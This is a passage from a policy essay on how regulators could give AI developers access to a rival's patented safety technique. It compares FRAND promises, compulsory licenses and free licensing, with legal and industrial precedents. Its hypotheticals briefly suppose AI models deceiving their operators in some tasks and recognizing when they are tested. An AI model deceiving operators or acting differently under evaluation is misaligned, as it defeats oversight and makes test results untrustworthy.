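- it has told the user which patent is at issue and how the user infringes it;
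- it has made a specific written offer, including the royalty and the method of calculation, once the user has said it is willing to take a license;
- the user keeps using the patent without responding to the offer diligently and in good faith.

A user that rejects the offer must promptly make a written counteroffer on FRAND terms if it wants to argue that the owner is abusing its position. The owner can sue for unpaid royalties at any time.

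The first condition would normally be hard to meet for an AI training method, because outsiders can't see whether a rival uses it. A mandate removes this difficulty, since rivals then have to tell the regulator that they use the method.

### The law in late 2026

The US government now favors injunctions more than it did a few years ago. In 2025 and early 2026, the US Patent and Trademark Office and the Justice Department filed three statements in patent disputes, arguing that injunctions or import bans should be available. In one, they warned that courts could otherwise end up running a compulsory licensing system, in which anyone could infringe a patent and pay the court's rate. The statement in a case against Samsung took no position on who should win, and none of the filings had led to an injunction by March 2026.

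In a dispute over memory chips, the two agencies argued that the trade commission should ban infringing imports except in "truly extraordinary circumstances related to public health or safety". An AI regulator shouldn't count on that exception, because the commission banned a saw that protects users' fingers even though it must already consider public health and welfare before it bans a product.

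American competition law may not help much either. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Again Pushes Back Against Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that the Justice Department told a court in April that failing to negotiate on RAND terms is not in itself exclusionary conduct. A developer that thinks an owner has broken its promise would therefore do better to sue for breach of contract.

In April 2023, the European Commission proposed a regulation to settle royalties on standard-essential patents outside the courts. It would have created a public register of these patents, checks on whether they were really essential, and a conciliation procedure for setting FRAND terms. Parliament backed it by 454 votes to 83, but the Commission withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*. Parliament sued the next month to annul the withdrawal, arguing among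 other things that the Commission had upset the balance of power between EU institutions, according to EUR-Lex's *European Parliament v European Commission* (2026).

British courts set worldwide license rates, but slowly and inconsistently. In patent owner Optis's dispute with Apple over mobile phone patents, the trial judge awarded Optis $56 million and the Court of Appeal raised this to $502 million. On December 2, 2026, the UK Supreme Court (2026) set aside the higher figure. Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court's Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal had relied partly on a license between Optis and Google, which the Supreme Court considered unreliable because it implied too high a rate. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) put the implied total for all owners of 4G patents at about $40 per device.

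A different trial judge must now recalculate the sum, for sales going back to 2013. The Supreme Court also ruled that the six-year limit on old claims counts when a court calculates royalties for past use, which makes a long delay somewhat more attractive to users.

Two courts reached figures that differed by a factor of nine, even though the industry had many earlier licenses to compare. A new AI safety technique might have no earlier licenses, and it would be out of date long before a case this long ended.

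### A percentage of what?

Stanley Black & Decker also complained that SawStop calculated its royalty on the price of the whole saw, when it had invented only the part that senses a hand and stops the blade. CPSC's figures show how much this matters. The agency expected the cheapest saws to cost at least $400 under the rule. In 2012 SawStop had put the added cost of its safety system at about $58 per saw, and another company had estimated $74. The table applies SawStop's 8% to each figure. (SawStop's pledge referred to the wholesale price, so the actual royalty on a $400 saw would have been below $32.)

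| Royalty base | Amount | Royalty at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole saw | $400 | $32.00 |
| Safety parts, SawStop's estimate | $58 | $4.64 |
| Safety parts, the other company's estimate | $74 | $5.92 |

The royalty on the whole saw is five to seven times as high, and it rises when the manufacturer improves parts other than the brake. A $2,000 saw with a better motor and a larger table would carry a $160 royalty for the same brake.

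The cost of the parts is not a fair measure of the invention's value either. An inventor who finds a way to save fingers with $20 of parts has done something more useful than one who needs $74, but would receive a smaller royalty. A promise that fixes the base without limiting the rate also achieves little, because an owner that must use the smaller base can ask for a higher percentage, such as 55% of $58 to get $32.

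The royalty on an AI filter would be a percentage of either the developer's revenue from its models or the cost of running the filter. Suppose a rival has $10 billion in revenue and spends $100 million a year on computing for the filter. At 8%, it would owe $800 million if the royalty were based on revenue and $8 million if it were based on running costs. A royalty on revenue would charge the rival for everything its models do well, including writing code and translating. With a royalty on running costs, the owner would lose half its income if it made the filter twice as efficient.

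A fixed fee per request, like Robart's rates in cents per unit, avoids both problems. If the rival handles two billion requests a day, a fee of a hundredth of a cent comes to $73 million a year. A training method is harder to price this way, because it leaves no separate component in the finished model.

### Unocal and California's gasoline

California's air regulator once wrote an invention by the oil company Unocal into a rule without knowing that Unocal had applied to patent it. This account comes mostly from the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2003). No court ever ruled on whether Unocal had deceived the regulator.

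In the late 1980s the California Air Resources Board began work on rules for cleaner gasoline. For the second, stricter set of rules, it relied on oil industry research and did no studies of its own. Unocal's scientists had found how several properties of gasoline affect a car's exhaust emissions. One of the most important was T50, the temperature at which half the fuel has evaporated. Unocal applied for a patent in December 1990.

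In June 1991 Unocal presented its results to the board's staff without mentioning its patent application. The staff's draft specifications did not yet include a limit on T50. On August 27 Unocal wrote to the board that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to the public. The board used Unocal's equations to set a T50 limit, and in November it adopted limits on eight properties of gasoline. Unocal's pending patent claims covered five of them.

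Unocal announced its patent in January 1995, shortly before the rules took effect. By then refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants. A jury awarded Unocal 5.75 cents for each gallon of infringing gasoline that six large refiners produced. Unocal offered licenses at 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon to refiners that were not fighting it in court.

Californians bought about 14.8 billion gallons of gasoline a year, and the summer recipe that the patents covered applied for up to eight months:

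14.8 billion × 8/12 × $0.0575 ≈ $567 million a year

The FTC's estimate was more than $500 million, and Unocal's economist testified that drivers would pay 90% of any royalty. At the rates in Unocal's licenses, the total would have been about $118 million to $335 million.

The FTC's case took more than two years. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in November 2003, and the commissioners revived it in July 2004. The trial ended in January 2005, and the judge had not yet ruled when the oil company Chevron agreed to buy Unocal for about $18 billion. In June 2005 the FTC settled the case and its objections to the merger together. The companies agreed to stop collecting royalties and to release the patents to the public. Chevron's wish to complete the purchase probably helped the FTC get these terms, and regulators can't count on having that leverage in other cases.

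A standards body's form would have made Unocal disclose the application and either promise a license or openly decline. With that information in 1991, the board could have set different limits or negotiated before refiners had spent any money. AI regulators also depend on companies for much of their evidence. They should ask about pending applications as well as patents, since patent offices normally keep applications confidential for the first 18 months.

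### How common is hold-up?

Galetovic, Haber and Levine argued in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup* (2015) that hold-up is mostly a theoretical worry. They reasoned that if owners of standard-essential patents were overcharging, products that depend on those patents should get better and cheaper more slowly than other products. Instead, they found that quality-adjusted prices in these industries had fallen faster than almost anywhere else in the American economy. Prices also did not start falling faster after court decisions such as *eBay* weakened the patent owners' position.

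This is good evidence that hold-up has not crippled the phone and computer industries, but weaker evidence that owners don't overcharge. Chips were becoming cheaper for other reasons, and prices might have fallen faster without overcharging. Many of the owners had also made FRAND promises, so the study can't show what they would have charged without them.

Fusco and Sterzi argue that an injunction can give an owner bargaining power far beyond its invention's value when a product combines many inventions and switching is expensive. Their paper, described in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (2026), examined patent suits in five European countries from 2010 to 2019. The claimant and defendant worked in the same main industry in only 32.8% of pairings. This suggests that many claimants were not protecting their own sales, but it doesn't show that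 they were paid too much.

Motorola's demand and Unocal's royalties are more direct evidence that owners sometimes attempt hold-up. An AI mandate would resemble the gasoline case more than the phone industry, because one owner would control the required technique and every developer would need it by a fixed date. Even if hold-up is rare, a promise is worth asking for, because an owner that intends to charge a reasonable price gives up little by making it.

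### Know-how, updates and a place to settle the price

A typical FRAND promise covers only patents. It would not give rivals the know-how behind the laboratory's training method, and if the laboratory kept the method secret, the promise would give them nothing. A regulator would have to ask separately for training examples, test results and help from the laboratory's engineers, and agree on a price for them. The laboratory could reasonably object that its engineers would reveal other secrets while helping rivals.

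Updates matter more for AI than for saws, because attackers keep finding new ways around a filter, while a saw brake that works this year will work the same way next year. An owner could fully honor a patent license and still keep the latest filter for itself, leaving its rivals with last year's. The promise would have to entitle every developer to the same version at the same time, including urgent fixes.

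The regulator must also decide who settles disputes over the price. A standards body's members and users can rely on a written licensing promise that courts now enforce. SawStop made its pledge in a petition to CPSC, and it is doubtful that a competitor could have enforced it, particularly after the company was sold. A regulator that chooses a technique itself would need a signed agreement that every developer can enforce in court and that binds anyone who later buys the patents.

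Recent British cases offer some help. Monckton Chambers' *Tesla v InterDigital & Avanci* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court let Tesla challenge the rates of Avanci, which licenses 5G patents for many owners. Avanci itself had made no promise to a standards body, according to Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital*. In another case, the Court of Appeal accepted an offer from Nokia that combined a temporary license with arbitration to set the final rate.

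Bonadio and Solanki, whose criticism appears in *Bonadio et al. on SEP/FRAND issues* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2026), object that this forces arbitration on users who never agreed to it and lets the owner choose where the dispute is heard. German judges and Europe's Unified Patent Court have also issued orders to stop companies from seeking temporary licenses in Britain. Such conflicts between courts would be awkward for an AI developer that sells the same model everywhere.

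A regulator could avoid much of this by appointing the arbitrator before it adopts the technique. Every rival could then start using the filter on the first day and pay a provisional fee. If a rival paid $50 million and the arbitrator later set the rate at $30 million, the owner would refund $20 million. No rival would have to run a model without the filter while the two sides argued over the fee.

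## The case for compulsory licenses set by law

A licensing promise works only if the owner is willing to make one. The hypothetical laboratory may earn more by keeping its method from rivals, just as SawStop preferred to sell saws rather than license its technology to Grizzly. Under a compulsory license, the state lets rivals use the technique without the owner's consent, and an official or a judge sets the price if the two sides can't agree.

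Supporters argue that if a government requires every company to use a technique but lets the patent owner refuse to license it, the other companies must either break the safety rule or infringe the patent. Congress tried to avoid this conflict when it rewrote American air pollution law in 1970.

### Section 308 of the Clean Air Act

The 1970 law set limits that many companies didn't know how to meet. The Senate committee behind it noted that companies differed greatly in technical ability and that many were too small to do their own research, according to *Incentives & Awards*, a federal study from 1976. Section 308 was meant to help them. *Compulsory Patent Licenses and Environmental Protection*, a 1993 article in the *Tulane Environmental Law Journal*, quotes its conditions. At the request of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Attorney General must find that:

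- a company needs the patented invention to meet the limits for new factories and power plants, for hazardous air pollutants or for new motor vehicles;
- the invention is in public or commercial use, or intended for it, and is not otherwise reasonably available;
- there is no reasonable alternative way to comply;
- without a license, competition may suffer substantially or a monopoly may tend to form.

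The Attorney General can then certify these findings to a federal district court, which holds a hearing and may order the owner to license the patent on reasonable terms. The company that needs the license can't go to the court itself and must first persuade the EPA, which may refuse.

In the Federal Register (1994), the EPA estimated that a petition would take 21 hours to prepare and cost $1,482. But each petition can cover only one patent. If a manufacturer needed 100 patents to build a saw brake, the 100 petitions would take about 2,100 hours to prepare before the first hearing. The petitioner must also show that it made reasonable efforts to get a license from the owner. According to eCFR's *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994), these rules were still in force in July 2026.

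The EPA had never used section 308 by 1993, according to the Tulane article, and there seems to be no record of a license under it since. This may be partly because the agency avoided requiring patented devices. In 1992 it was deciding how to limit emissions of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. It concluded that a patent on one control device made that control "unachievable" for some existing machines. The article argues that the agency could have sought a license instead of ruling the device out, because section 308 covers this pollutant.

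The section's conditions probably discouraged its use too. Most pollution limits are performance standards, and a company that can meet the limit in another way doesn't qualify for a license. Many owners of pollution controls are in business to sell them, so they have little reason to refuse.

In 1982 companies told the American Bar Association that the EPA's power to compel licenses played no part in their decisions to grant them, although 16% of those that knew of the power considered it when deciding whether to fund an idea. An unused power can still work as a threat, but the EPA had by then left this one unused for 12 years, so owners had little to fear from it.

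### A quicker route for atomic energy

Section 153 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave one agency control of the whole compulsory licensing process. A company licensed to do nuclear work could apply to the Atomic Energy Commission for a patent license, and the commission had to hold a hearing within 60 days. It had to grant the license if it found that the invention and the applicant's work were "of primary importance" and that the patent owner would not license on reasonable terms. The commission also set the royalty if the companies couldn't agree, and no court could issue an injunction against the licensed use. The applicant didn't have to prove that it had no alternative or that competition would suffer.

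Representative Chet Holifield explained in 1969 that Congress was so strict with owners because the government was paying for nearly all the research, which would otherwise give its contractors an unfair advantage. That argument is weaker for AI companies, which pay for most of their own safety research.

*Incentives & Awards* reprints an exchange from 1959 about a case much like the laboratory's. James Ramey, who later became a commissioner, asked what would happen if a company developed a reactor safety device at its own expense and applied for a patent, and another company wanted to use it. The commission's patent counsel, Roland Anderson, replied that anyone could use the device until the patent was issued, and that companies often agreed on royalties in advance. He didn't think the pending patent would hold back use of the device.

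The commission called section 153 a "reserve power" and had not used it by 1964. In the mid-1970s Hewlett-Packard applied for a license to a patent on a detector that used radioactive nickel to find traces of pesticides. Hewlett-Packard said it faced an injunction and that its competitor Tracor had rejected a royalty of $40 per detector, the rate other licensees paid. No license is known to have resulted. Section 153 covers only patents applied for before September 1, 1979, so it no longer has a practical effect.

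### What trade law permits

The United States has no general law on compulsory patent licenses, but most other countries do. Their laws must respect Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. WTO (2014) describes the agreement as a balance between encouraging future inventions and letting people use existing ones. Under the text in IPPT's *Article 31* and the rest of the article:

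- officials must consider each license on its own merits;
- the applicant must first have tried to get a license on reasonable commercial terms, except in an emergency or for public noncommercial use;
- the license must be nonexclusive, limited to its purpose and mainly for the domestic market, and officials must be able to end it when the reason for it disappears;
- the owner must receive adequate payment, taking the license's economic value into account;
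- a court or another independent authority must be able to review both the license and the payment.

Article 31 doesn't limit the reasons for granting a license, so a government could grant one to make AI models safer. But a law that automatically licensed every AI safety patent could be challenged, because officials must consider each case individually. The restriction to the domestic market is awkward for a developer that serves the same model worldwide. A license from one government would not protect the developer from the laboratory's patents in other countries.

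Article 31 is stricter about semiconductor technology. A government can license it only for public noncommercial use or to correct conduct that a court or agency has found anticompetitive. If an owner built its safety technique into a chip, other companies probably could not get a license just because a regulator required the technique.

### India's license for sorafenib

The best-known compulsory license is for sorafenib, a drug that can prolong the lives of people with advanced kidney or liver cancer. Bayer held the Indian patent and sold the drug as Nexavar. The Indian manufacturer Natco asked Bayer for a license in December 2010 without success. In July 2011, Natco applied to India's patent office, which granted the license in March 2012.

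| | Bayer's Nexavar | Natco's version |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a month's treatment | 280,428 rupees (about $5,600) | 8,880 rupees (about $180) |
| Royalty to Bayer at the original 6% | | 533 rupees |
| Royalty to Bayer at 7%, after appeal | | 622 rupees |

The price fell by about 97%. At the original royalty rate, Bayer would need royalties from 526 of Natco's patients to match its revenue from one of its own at full price, although it had no manufacturing costs for Natco's patients.

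Indian law lets a company apply for a compulsory license three years after a patent is granted, on any of three grounds. The patent office accepted all three in Bayer's case: Bayer was supplying just over 2% of the patients who needed the drug, the price was not reasonably affordable, and Bayer was not "working" the patent in India because it imported the product.

Bayer argued that Cipla, another Indian company, was already selling a cheaper version. The patent office gave the argument little weight because Bayer was suing Cipla to stop those sales. Once SawStop had sued Felder, CPSC could have discounted Felder's saw as an alternative for the same reason.

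Natco obtained the license in about eight months and kept selling the drug while Bayer appealed. The appeals ended in December 2014, when India's Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That is a much better record than that of patent disputes over FRAND terms, where the price can still be in litigation a decade later.

India's three-year wait would be a serious drawback for AI, where methods go out of date quickly. India was also trying to solve a different problem. Patients couldn't afford the drug, so the state let another company sell it for less. The laboratory's rivals could afford a large royalty, but they would need the state's help because the laboratory might refuse to sell them a license at any price.

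### HIV drugs in Brazil and Thailand

In May 2007 Brazil issued a compulsory license for efavirenz, an HIV drug that Merck sold to the government for $1.59 a tablet. Merck had offered to cut the price to $1.10, but Indian manufacturers charged about $0.45. Brazil was treating about 75,000 people with the drug, one tablet a day, so the cheaper supply was worth roughly:

75,000 × 365 × ($1.10 − $0.45) ≈ $17.8 million a year

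That was the saving compared with Merck's last offer. Compared with the old price, the saving was about $31 million. Brazil set Merck's royalty at 1.5%.

Brazil also wanted to make the drug itself, which proved harder than getting permission. A government laboratory did not deliver its own tablets until early 2009, partly because its chemists had to work out manufacturing steps that the patent didn't explain. Patients did not have to wait, because Brazil could import tablets from Indian companies that already knew how to make them. If only one AI laboratory knows how to make a training method work, its rivals will have no experienced supplier.

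Another problem is that an owner forced to license one product can still withhold the next. In January 2007, Thailand issued a compulsory license for Kaletra, an HIV drug made by the American company Abbott. Abbott responded by withdrawing its applications to register several new medicines there, including a version of Kaletra that didn't need refrigeration. It partly reversed itself after protests. The owner of an AI safety filter could similarly withhold updates.

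A credible threat to override a patent is sometimes enough to make its owner lower the price. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to buy generic copies of Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a tablet to $0.95, which saved $82 million on an order of 100 million tablets. Bayer had reason to believe him, because federal law lets the government use a patented invention and pay for it afterward.

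### Voluntary pools, march-in rights and the EU's crisis law

The Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, secures similar access by agreement. It negotiates licenses with patent owners and passes them on to generic manufacturers. In 2021, for instance, Pfizer agreed to let manufacturers supply its COVID-19 drug Paxlovid to 95 countries with about 53% of the world's population.

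Companies join the pool partly because they give up little. Most of the countries it covers are poor, and the companies keep their exclusive sales in rich ones. The laboratory would have much more to lose by joining an AI safety pool, because its rivals compete with it in its most profitable markets.

The US government has another power over inventions made with federal research money. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and companies patent these inventions, with the stated aim of getting them used. The agency that paid for the research can "march in" and require the owner to license the invention to others on reasonable terms. The grounds for doing so include a health or safety need that the owner isn't reasonably satisfying and a requirement for public use in federal regulations. The second ground would fit a federal AI safety mandate well.

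No agency is known to have compelled a license this way. The National Institutes of Health has repeatedly refused to do so over drug prices, most recently in 2023 for the prostate cancer drug Xtandi. In August 2025 the Commerce Department opened a march-in process against Harvard, but it did so during a wider dispute between the government and the university. Even if agencies became more willing, they could compel licenses only for federally funded inventions. Those might include a university's method for inspecting models, but not one that a laboratory paid for itself.

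The newest compulsory licensing power comes from EU Regulation 2025/2645, which took effect in every EU country on January 19, 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. The regulation lets EU authorities grant one license for the whole Union. Greece's patent office, OBI, lists the conditions: the EU must already have declared a crisis or emergency, the invention must be necessary to supply crisis-related products, and the license must be a last resort.

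A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks might lead to such a declaration, and the owner of a patented filter might then have to license it if officials first decided that the filter was a crisis-related product. The regulation can't help a regulator that wants safer models before a disaster. It also covers only patents and related rights, so it wouldn't give anyone access to a secret training method.

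### What a patent license leaves out

Competent chemists can copy and check the chemical structure of the drug sorafenib. But a license to the AI laboratory's patent, if it had one, would not include its code, training examples or know-how.

The Senate saw this problem in 1970, and its version of section 308 covered trade secrets and know-how as well as patents. It defined know-how to include manuals, blueprints, drawings and specifications. According to the Congressional Record (1970), Senator Howard Baker warned that it would be "unworkable" to make every industry disclose secrets that it did not use commercially, and the Senate narrowed the text. The House and Senate removed trade secrets and know-how altogether in their final negotiations.

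The Senate's original definition would be a good start for an AI law. Training examples, code and test results are at least as easy to hand over as blueprints. A court could also order engineers to answer questions, but it would struggle to tell whether they had explained everything important. The laboratory could explain as little as possible and blame its rivals' poor results on their incompetence.

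Compulsory licensing is easier for code than for know-how, because American copyright law already contains compulsory licenses. Cable companies can retransmit television broadcasts without the copyright owner's consent if they pay a fee set under the law. Congress has also changed such a fee directly, raising it from 12 to 17.5 cents per subscriber for some satellite broadcasts, according to the 1994 Federal Register.

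### Pesticide data and Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Pesticide law provides the best American precedent for making a company share the benefit of secret information. Before selling a new pesticide, a manufacturer must give the EPA studies of the product's effects on health and the environment. These studies can cost millions of dollars, and a second manufacturer of the same chemical would have to repeat them if it couldn't rely on the first company's results.

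Congress set the terms in 1978. For a new active ingredient, the first company has exclusive use of its data for ten years. After that, another manufacturer can rely on the data if it offers to pay, and an arbitrator sets the price if the two sides can't agree. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a user that refuses loses its registration. Later applicants can rely on the data for free once 15 years have passed since the first company submitted them.

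Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on data for its pesticides, sued the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes property for public use. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's data depended mainly on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted them.

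| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Was sharing a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No guarantee against use by the agency for other applicants | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Protection for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, to the extent that arbitration didn't pay enough |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited protection, followed by shared use | No |

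After the 1978 change, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. The court did not forbid sharing even for the middle period. Monsanto could use the new arrangement and then sue the government for any compensation still owed.

An AI law could follow this timetable by requiring developers to submit details of their most important safety methods before they release a powerful model, and by stating in advance when and at what price rivals could use those methods. The government might have to pay a developer for methods it had already given to officials under a promise of secrecy.

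The Supreme Court later made this less certain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had accepted a duty to hand over part of their crop by choosing to sell raisins. The court disagreed and said Monsanto's case was different: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A government would have to persuade judges that permission to sell a powerful AI model is more like permission to sell pesticides than raisins. The catastrophes that the state AI laws describe would help its argument, but those laws don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

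The precedent also has a practical limit. A second pesticide manufacturer sells the same chemical as the first, so the EPA can rely on the first company's toxicity studies without showing them to the second. A rival's AI model is a different product from the laboratory's, so regulators can learn little about one from tests on the other. The rival needs the method itself, which is closer to the manufacturing process that pesticide law still protects.

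The price would also be hard to set, because the pesticide statute gives arbitrators no formula. Suppose the laboratory spent $200 million on its method. If all five developers shared that cost equally, the four rivals would each pay $40 million. An arbitrator who considered what the method was worth to a company with $10 billion in revenue could reach a much higher figure. A new law should specify which approach to use, since rivals would otherwise have little idea what they owed.

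### Section 308 applied to the laboratory

Suppose Congress copied section 308 into an AI law and one of the four rivals asked for a license to the training method.

**The method must be patented.** This requirement is so basic that section 308 doesn't list it separately, but it may be the hardest to meet, because the laboratory has good reason to keep its method secret rather than patent it. Without a patent, the petition fails at once.

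The rival must need the method to comply with a legal requirement. No American AI law creates such a need yet, so nobody could meet this condition today. A new mandate that named the method would make the condition easy to meet.

The method must be in use and not otherwise available. The laboratory already uses it in models that it sells, which meets the first requirement. The second is clearly met if the laboratory refuses every request for a license. If it offers a license for $2 billion a year, a fifth of the rival's revenue, the court must decide whether that makes the method "reasonably available". An owner could use such an offer to prolong the case.

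**No reasonable alternative.** If the mandate named the method, a rival would have no other way to comply. Under a performance standard, such as a limit of one deception in 10,000 tasks, this is the hardest condition to meet. The laboratory that owns the patent could suggest other training methods, better monitoring or both. The rival could test some of these and report that they failed, but it couldn't test every possibility, and because models can recognize tests, neither side could be sure what the results meant.

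**Harm to competition** would be the easiest condition to meet, because four of the five developers would have to withdraw their models if they couldn't get a license. It would be harder to meet if three of the four already had licenses, because losing one developer might not reduce competition substantially, even if its customers were left with an unsafe model.

The last two conditions are also a poor fit for a safety law. Congress wrote section 308 to protect companies and competition, while an AI regulator would mainly want to protect the public. If the laboratory's method is much safer than the alternatives, the regulator should not have to show that the alternatives are unreasonable or that a monopoly would result. The Atomic Energy Act is a better model. Its test was whether an invention was of primary importance and whether the owner would license it on reasonable terms. A 60-day deadline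 for the hearing would also suit AI.

### Powers that exist now

Several existing laws could reach a patented AI safety technique, but none gives every private developer access to a secret one.

| Power | Could a government use it for an AI safety technique today? |
|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 308 | No, only for air pollution limits |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 153 | No, the patents it covers have expired |
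| US government use of patents | Yes, for its own systems and those its contractors supply to it |
| March-in rights | Yes, if federal money helped to pay for the invention |
| An American court's refusal to grant an injunction | Yes, but only after a patent owner sues |
| General patent laws in India and many other countries | Yes, if the case meets the local conditions |
| EU crisis licensing | Yes, in a declared crisis and for crisis-related products |
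| Pesticide data sharing | No |

A court can create something close to a compulsory license by letting an infringer continue and pay damages. In *City of Milwaukee v. Activated Sludge* (1934), an appeals court found that Milwaukee's sewage plant infringed a patent but refused to shut it down, because the city would have had to discharge raw sewage into Lake Michigan. A hospital system might get similar treatment if it depended on an AI model that used the laboratory's method. But the developer would have to infringe first and hope that the judge let it continue, and it could still face an import ban from the trade commission.

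Government use is the broadest power available under existing American law. The Defense Department could have a contractor use the laboratory's patented method in a military system, and the laboratory could sue only for compensation. But the laboratory could sue the contractor for infringement if the contractor sold the same model to banks.

Congress would have to pass a law to give every private developer a license. California, New York and Illinois can't do this for patents, because patent law is federal. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down a District of Columbia law against excessive prices for patented drugs, ruling that it interfered with the balance Congress had set between inventors and the public. A state that tried to set the royalty for an AI patent would probably lose for the same reason. It would have somewhat more freedom over trade secrets, which state law also protects,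 but might have to compensate the owner.

Governments almost everywhere would need new legislation to compel the laboratory to share its training examples, code, know-how and updates. A law that covered only patents would give the laboratory another reason to keep its best methods secret, since it would still decide whether to patent them.

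## The case for making safety techniques free to all

A compulsory license lets a developer use another company's safety technique, but the developer still has to pay, and the two sides may argue over the price for years. Making the technique free would avoid that dispute. The owner could give it away, or a government could buy it and let everyone use it.

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If the laboratory has spent $200 million developing its training method, another developer can adopt the method without adding to that development cost, though it must still pay for its own engineers and computing. Charging for the method can pay the laboratory back, but it can also exclude a developer that would have used the method if it were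 free.

The public loses most if the developer left without the method is the least careful one. Suppose the laboratory and its four rivals each handle a million tasks a day. The laboratory's models deceive their operators in 100 of those tasks, and each rival's models do so in 10,000, which makes 40,100 deceptions a day. If three rivals buy licenses and the fourth decides the price is too high, the total falls to 10,400, with 96% of them coming from the fourth rival. If the method is free and all four adopt it, the total is 500.

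### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

Giving away AI research can also make AI more dangerous, so Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered each kind of openness separately. He wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He was much more doubtful about publishing source code and scientific results.

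Bostrom's main worry was that sharing code could shrink the leading developer's lead. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of a very powerful system is finished. With a one-year lead, it can finish the controls and still be first. If everyone has the same code, its lead may be only a few weeks, and a less careful competitor will overtake it while it works on the controls. A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance. His example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

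If a safety method is free, developers can copy working controls instead of stopping to invent them. Bostrom also expected outsiders to be especially useful in safety research. Developers quickly find out when a system can't do something, but they can fool themselves for much longer about whether it is safe.

Bostrom called his analysis tentative, and he supports it with argument rather than measurement. The seat belt provides some evidence about what happens when a company gives away a safety technique.

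### What Volvo gave away

Records support parts of the popular story about the three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest and hips. In that story, Volvo invented the belt in 1959 and saved a million lives by giving the patent to the world.

Much of the early work took place at Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company. In the mid-1950s it had about 1,500 vehicles and a growing number of road accidents. It asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts, but they showed little interest and argued that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then designed a belt that ran diagonally across the chest. Volvo also offered a belt of this type, but its accident investigators found that people wearing one could be thrown out if a door opened.

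Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, to design a better belt. Bohlin added a strap across the hips and anchored both straps low beside the seat, so that the lap strap stayed on the pelvis instead of sliding up into the abdomen. In *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (1981), a history of the belt, Bohlin credited Odelgard and Weman with the pioneering work on which later designs built.

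Volvo probably let competitors use its three-point safety belt without payment, since the accounts that cover the question all agree on that, but it is less clear when it told them and on what terms. Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on August 29, 1958, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA). Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* calls it an "open patent" that anyone could use for free. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, the company made it available "immediately", while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963. The year-by-year list of Volvo's work on belts in Bohlin's 1981 history has no entry for freeing the patent.

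Competitors were slow to adopt the three-point belt design that Volvo had made free. By 1962 more than 60% of Swedish cars had some kind of front seat belt, but until the middle of the decade almost all the three-point belts were in Volvos, according to Bohlin. The belt manufacturer Klippan preferred its own three-point design and switched to Volvo's approach only in 1964. Swedish regulations issued in 1966 effectively banned the type of belt that Klippan had abandoned.

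The United States required seat belts in all new passenger cars from January 1, 1968, according to a letter from Dubbin (1996), chief counsel of the federal road safety agency NHTSA. The motoring club AAA Northeast says the rule required lap and shoulder belts in front but did not specify a design, so many carmakers installed two separate belts. Kahane, a statistician who studied car safety equipment for NHTSA, says American cars first got three-point belts in the 1970s.

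Volvo Car UK's *Volvo celebrates 70 years of the seatbelt saving lives* (2026) credits the free patent with speeding up laws that required belts. The American rule is poor evidence for this, because carmakers could comply without using Volvo's design. Volvo's accident data probably mattered more. In 1967 the company published a study of 28,000 accidents, which found that its belt reduced injuries by about half. In *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, Bohlin (1977) wrote that the study played a decisive role when American officials considered whether to keep the shoulder belt requirement, and when Australia decided to make wearing belts compulsory. He was judging the influence of his own work, but the timing is consistent with his account.

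### What made people wear the belt

A seat belt protects only the people who wear it. The table shows how many people wore one before and after various changes. The Swedish figures are from Bohlin, the German ones from DPMA, and the American ones from the CDC (the US public health agency) and NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

| Place and date | What the law required | Share of people wearing belts |
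|---|---|---|
| Volvos in Sweden, 1965–66 | Nothing, but Volvo fitted three-point belts as standard | 25–30% |
| Recent Volvos in Sweden, just before 1975 | Fitting | About 70% |
| Volvos in Sweden, 1975 | Fitting and wearing | About 95% |
| West Germany, before August 1984 | Fitting and wearing, with no fine | About 60% |
| West Germany, after August 1984 | The same, with a fine of 40 marks | Over 90% |
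| United States, 1981 | Fitting | About 11% |
| United States, 1997 | Fitting, and wearing in almost every state | 68% |
| United States, 2025 | The same | 91% |

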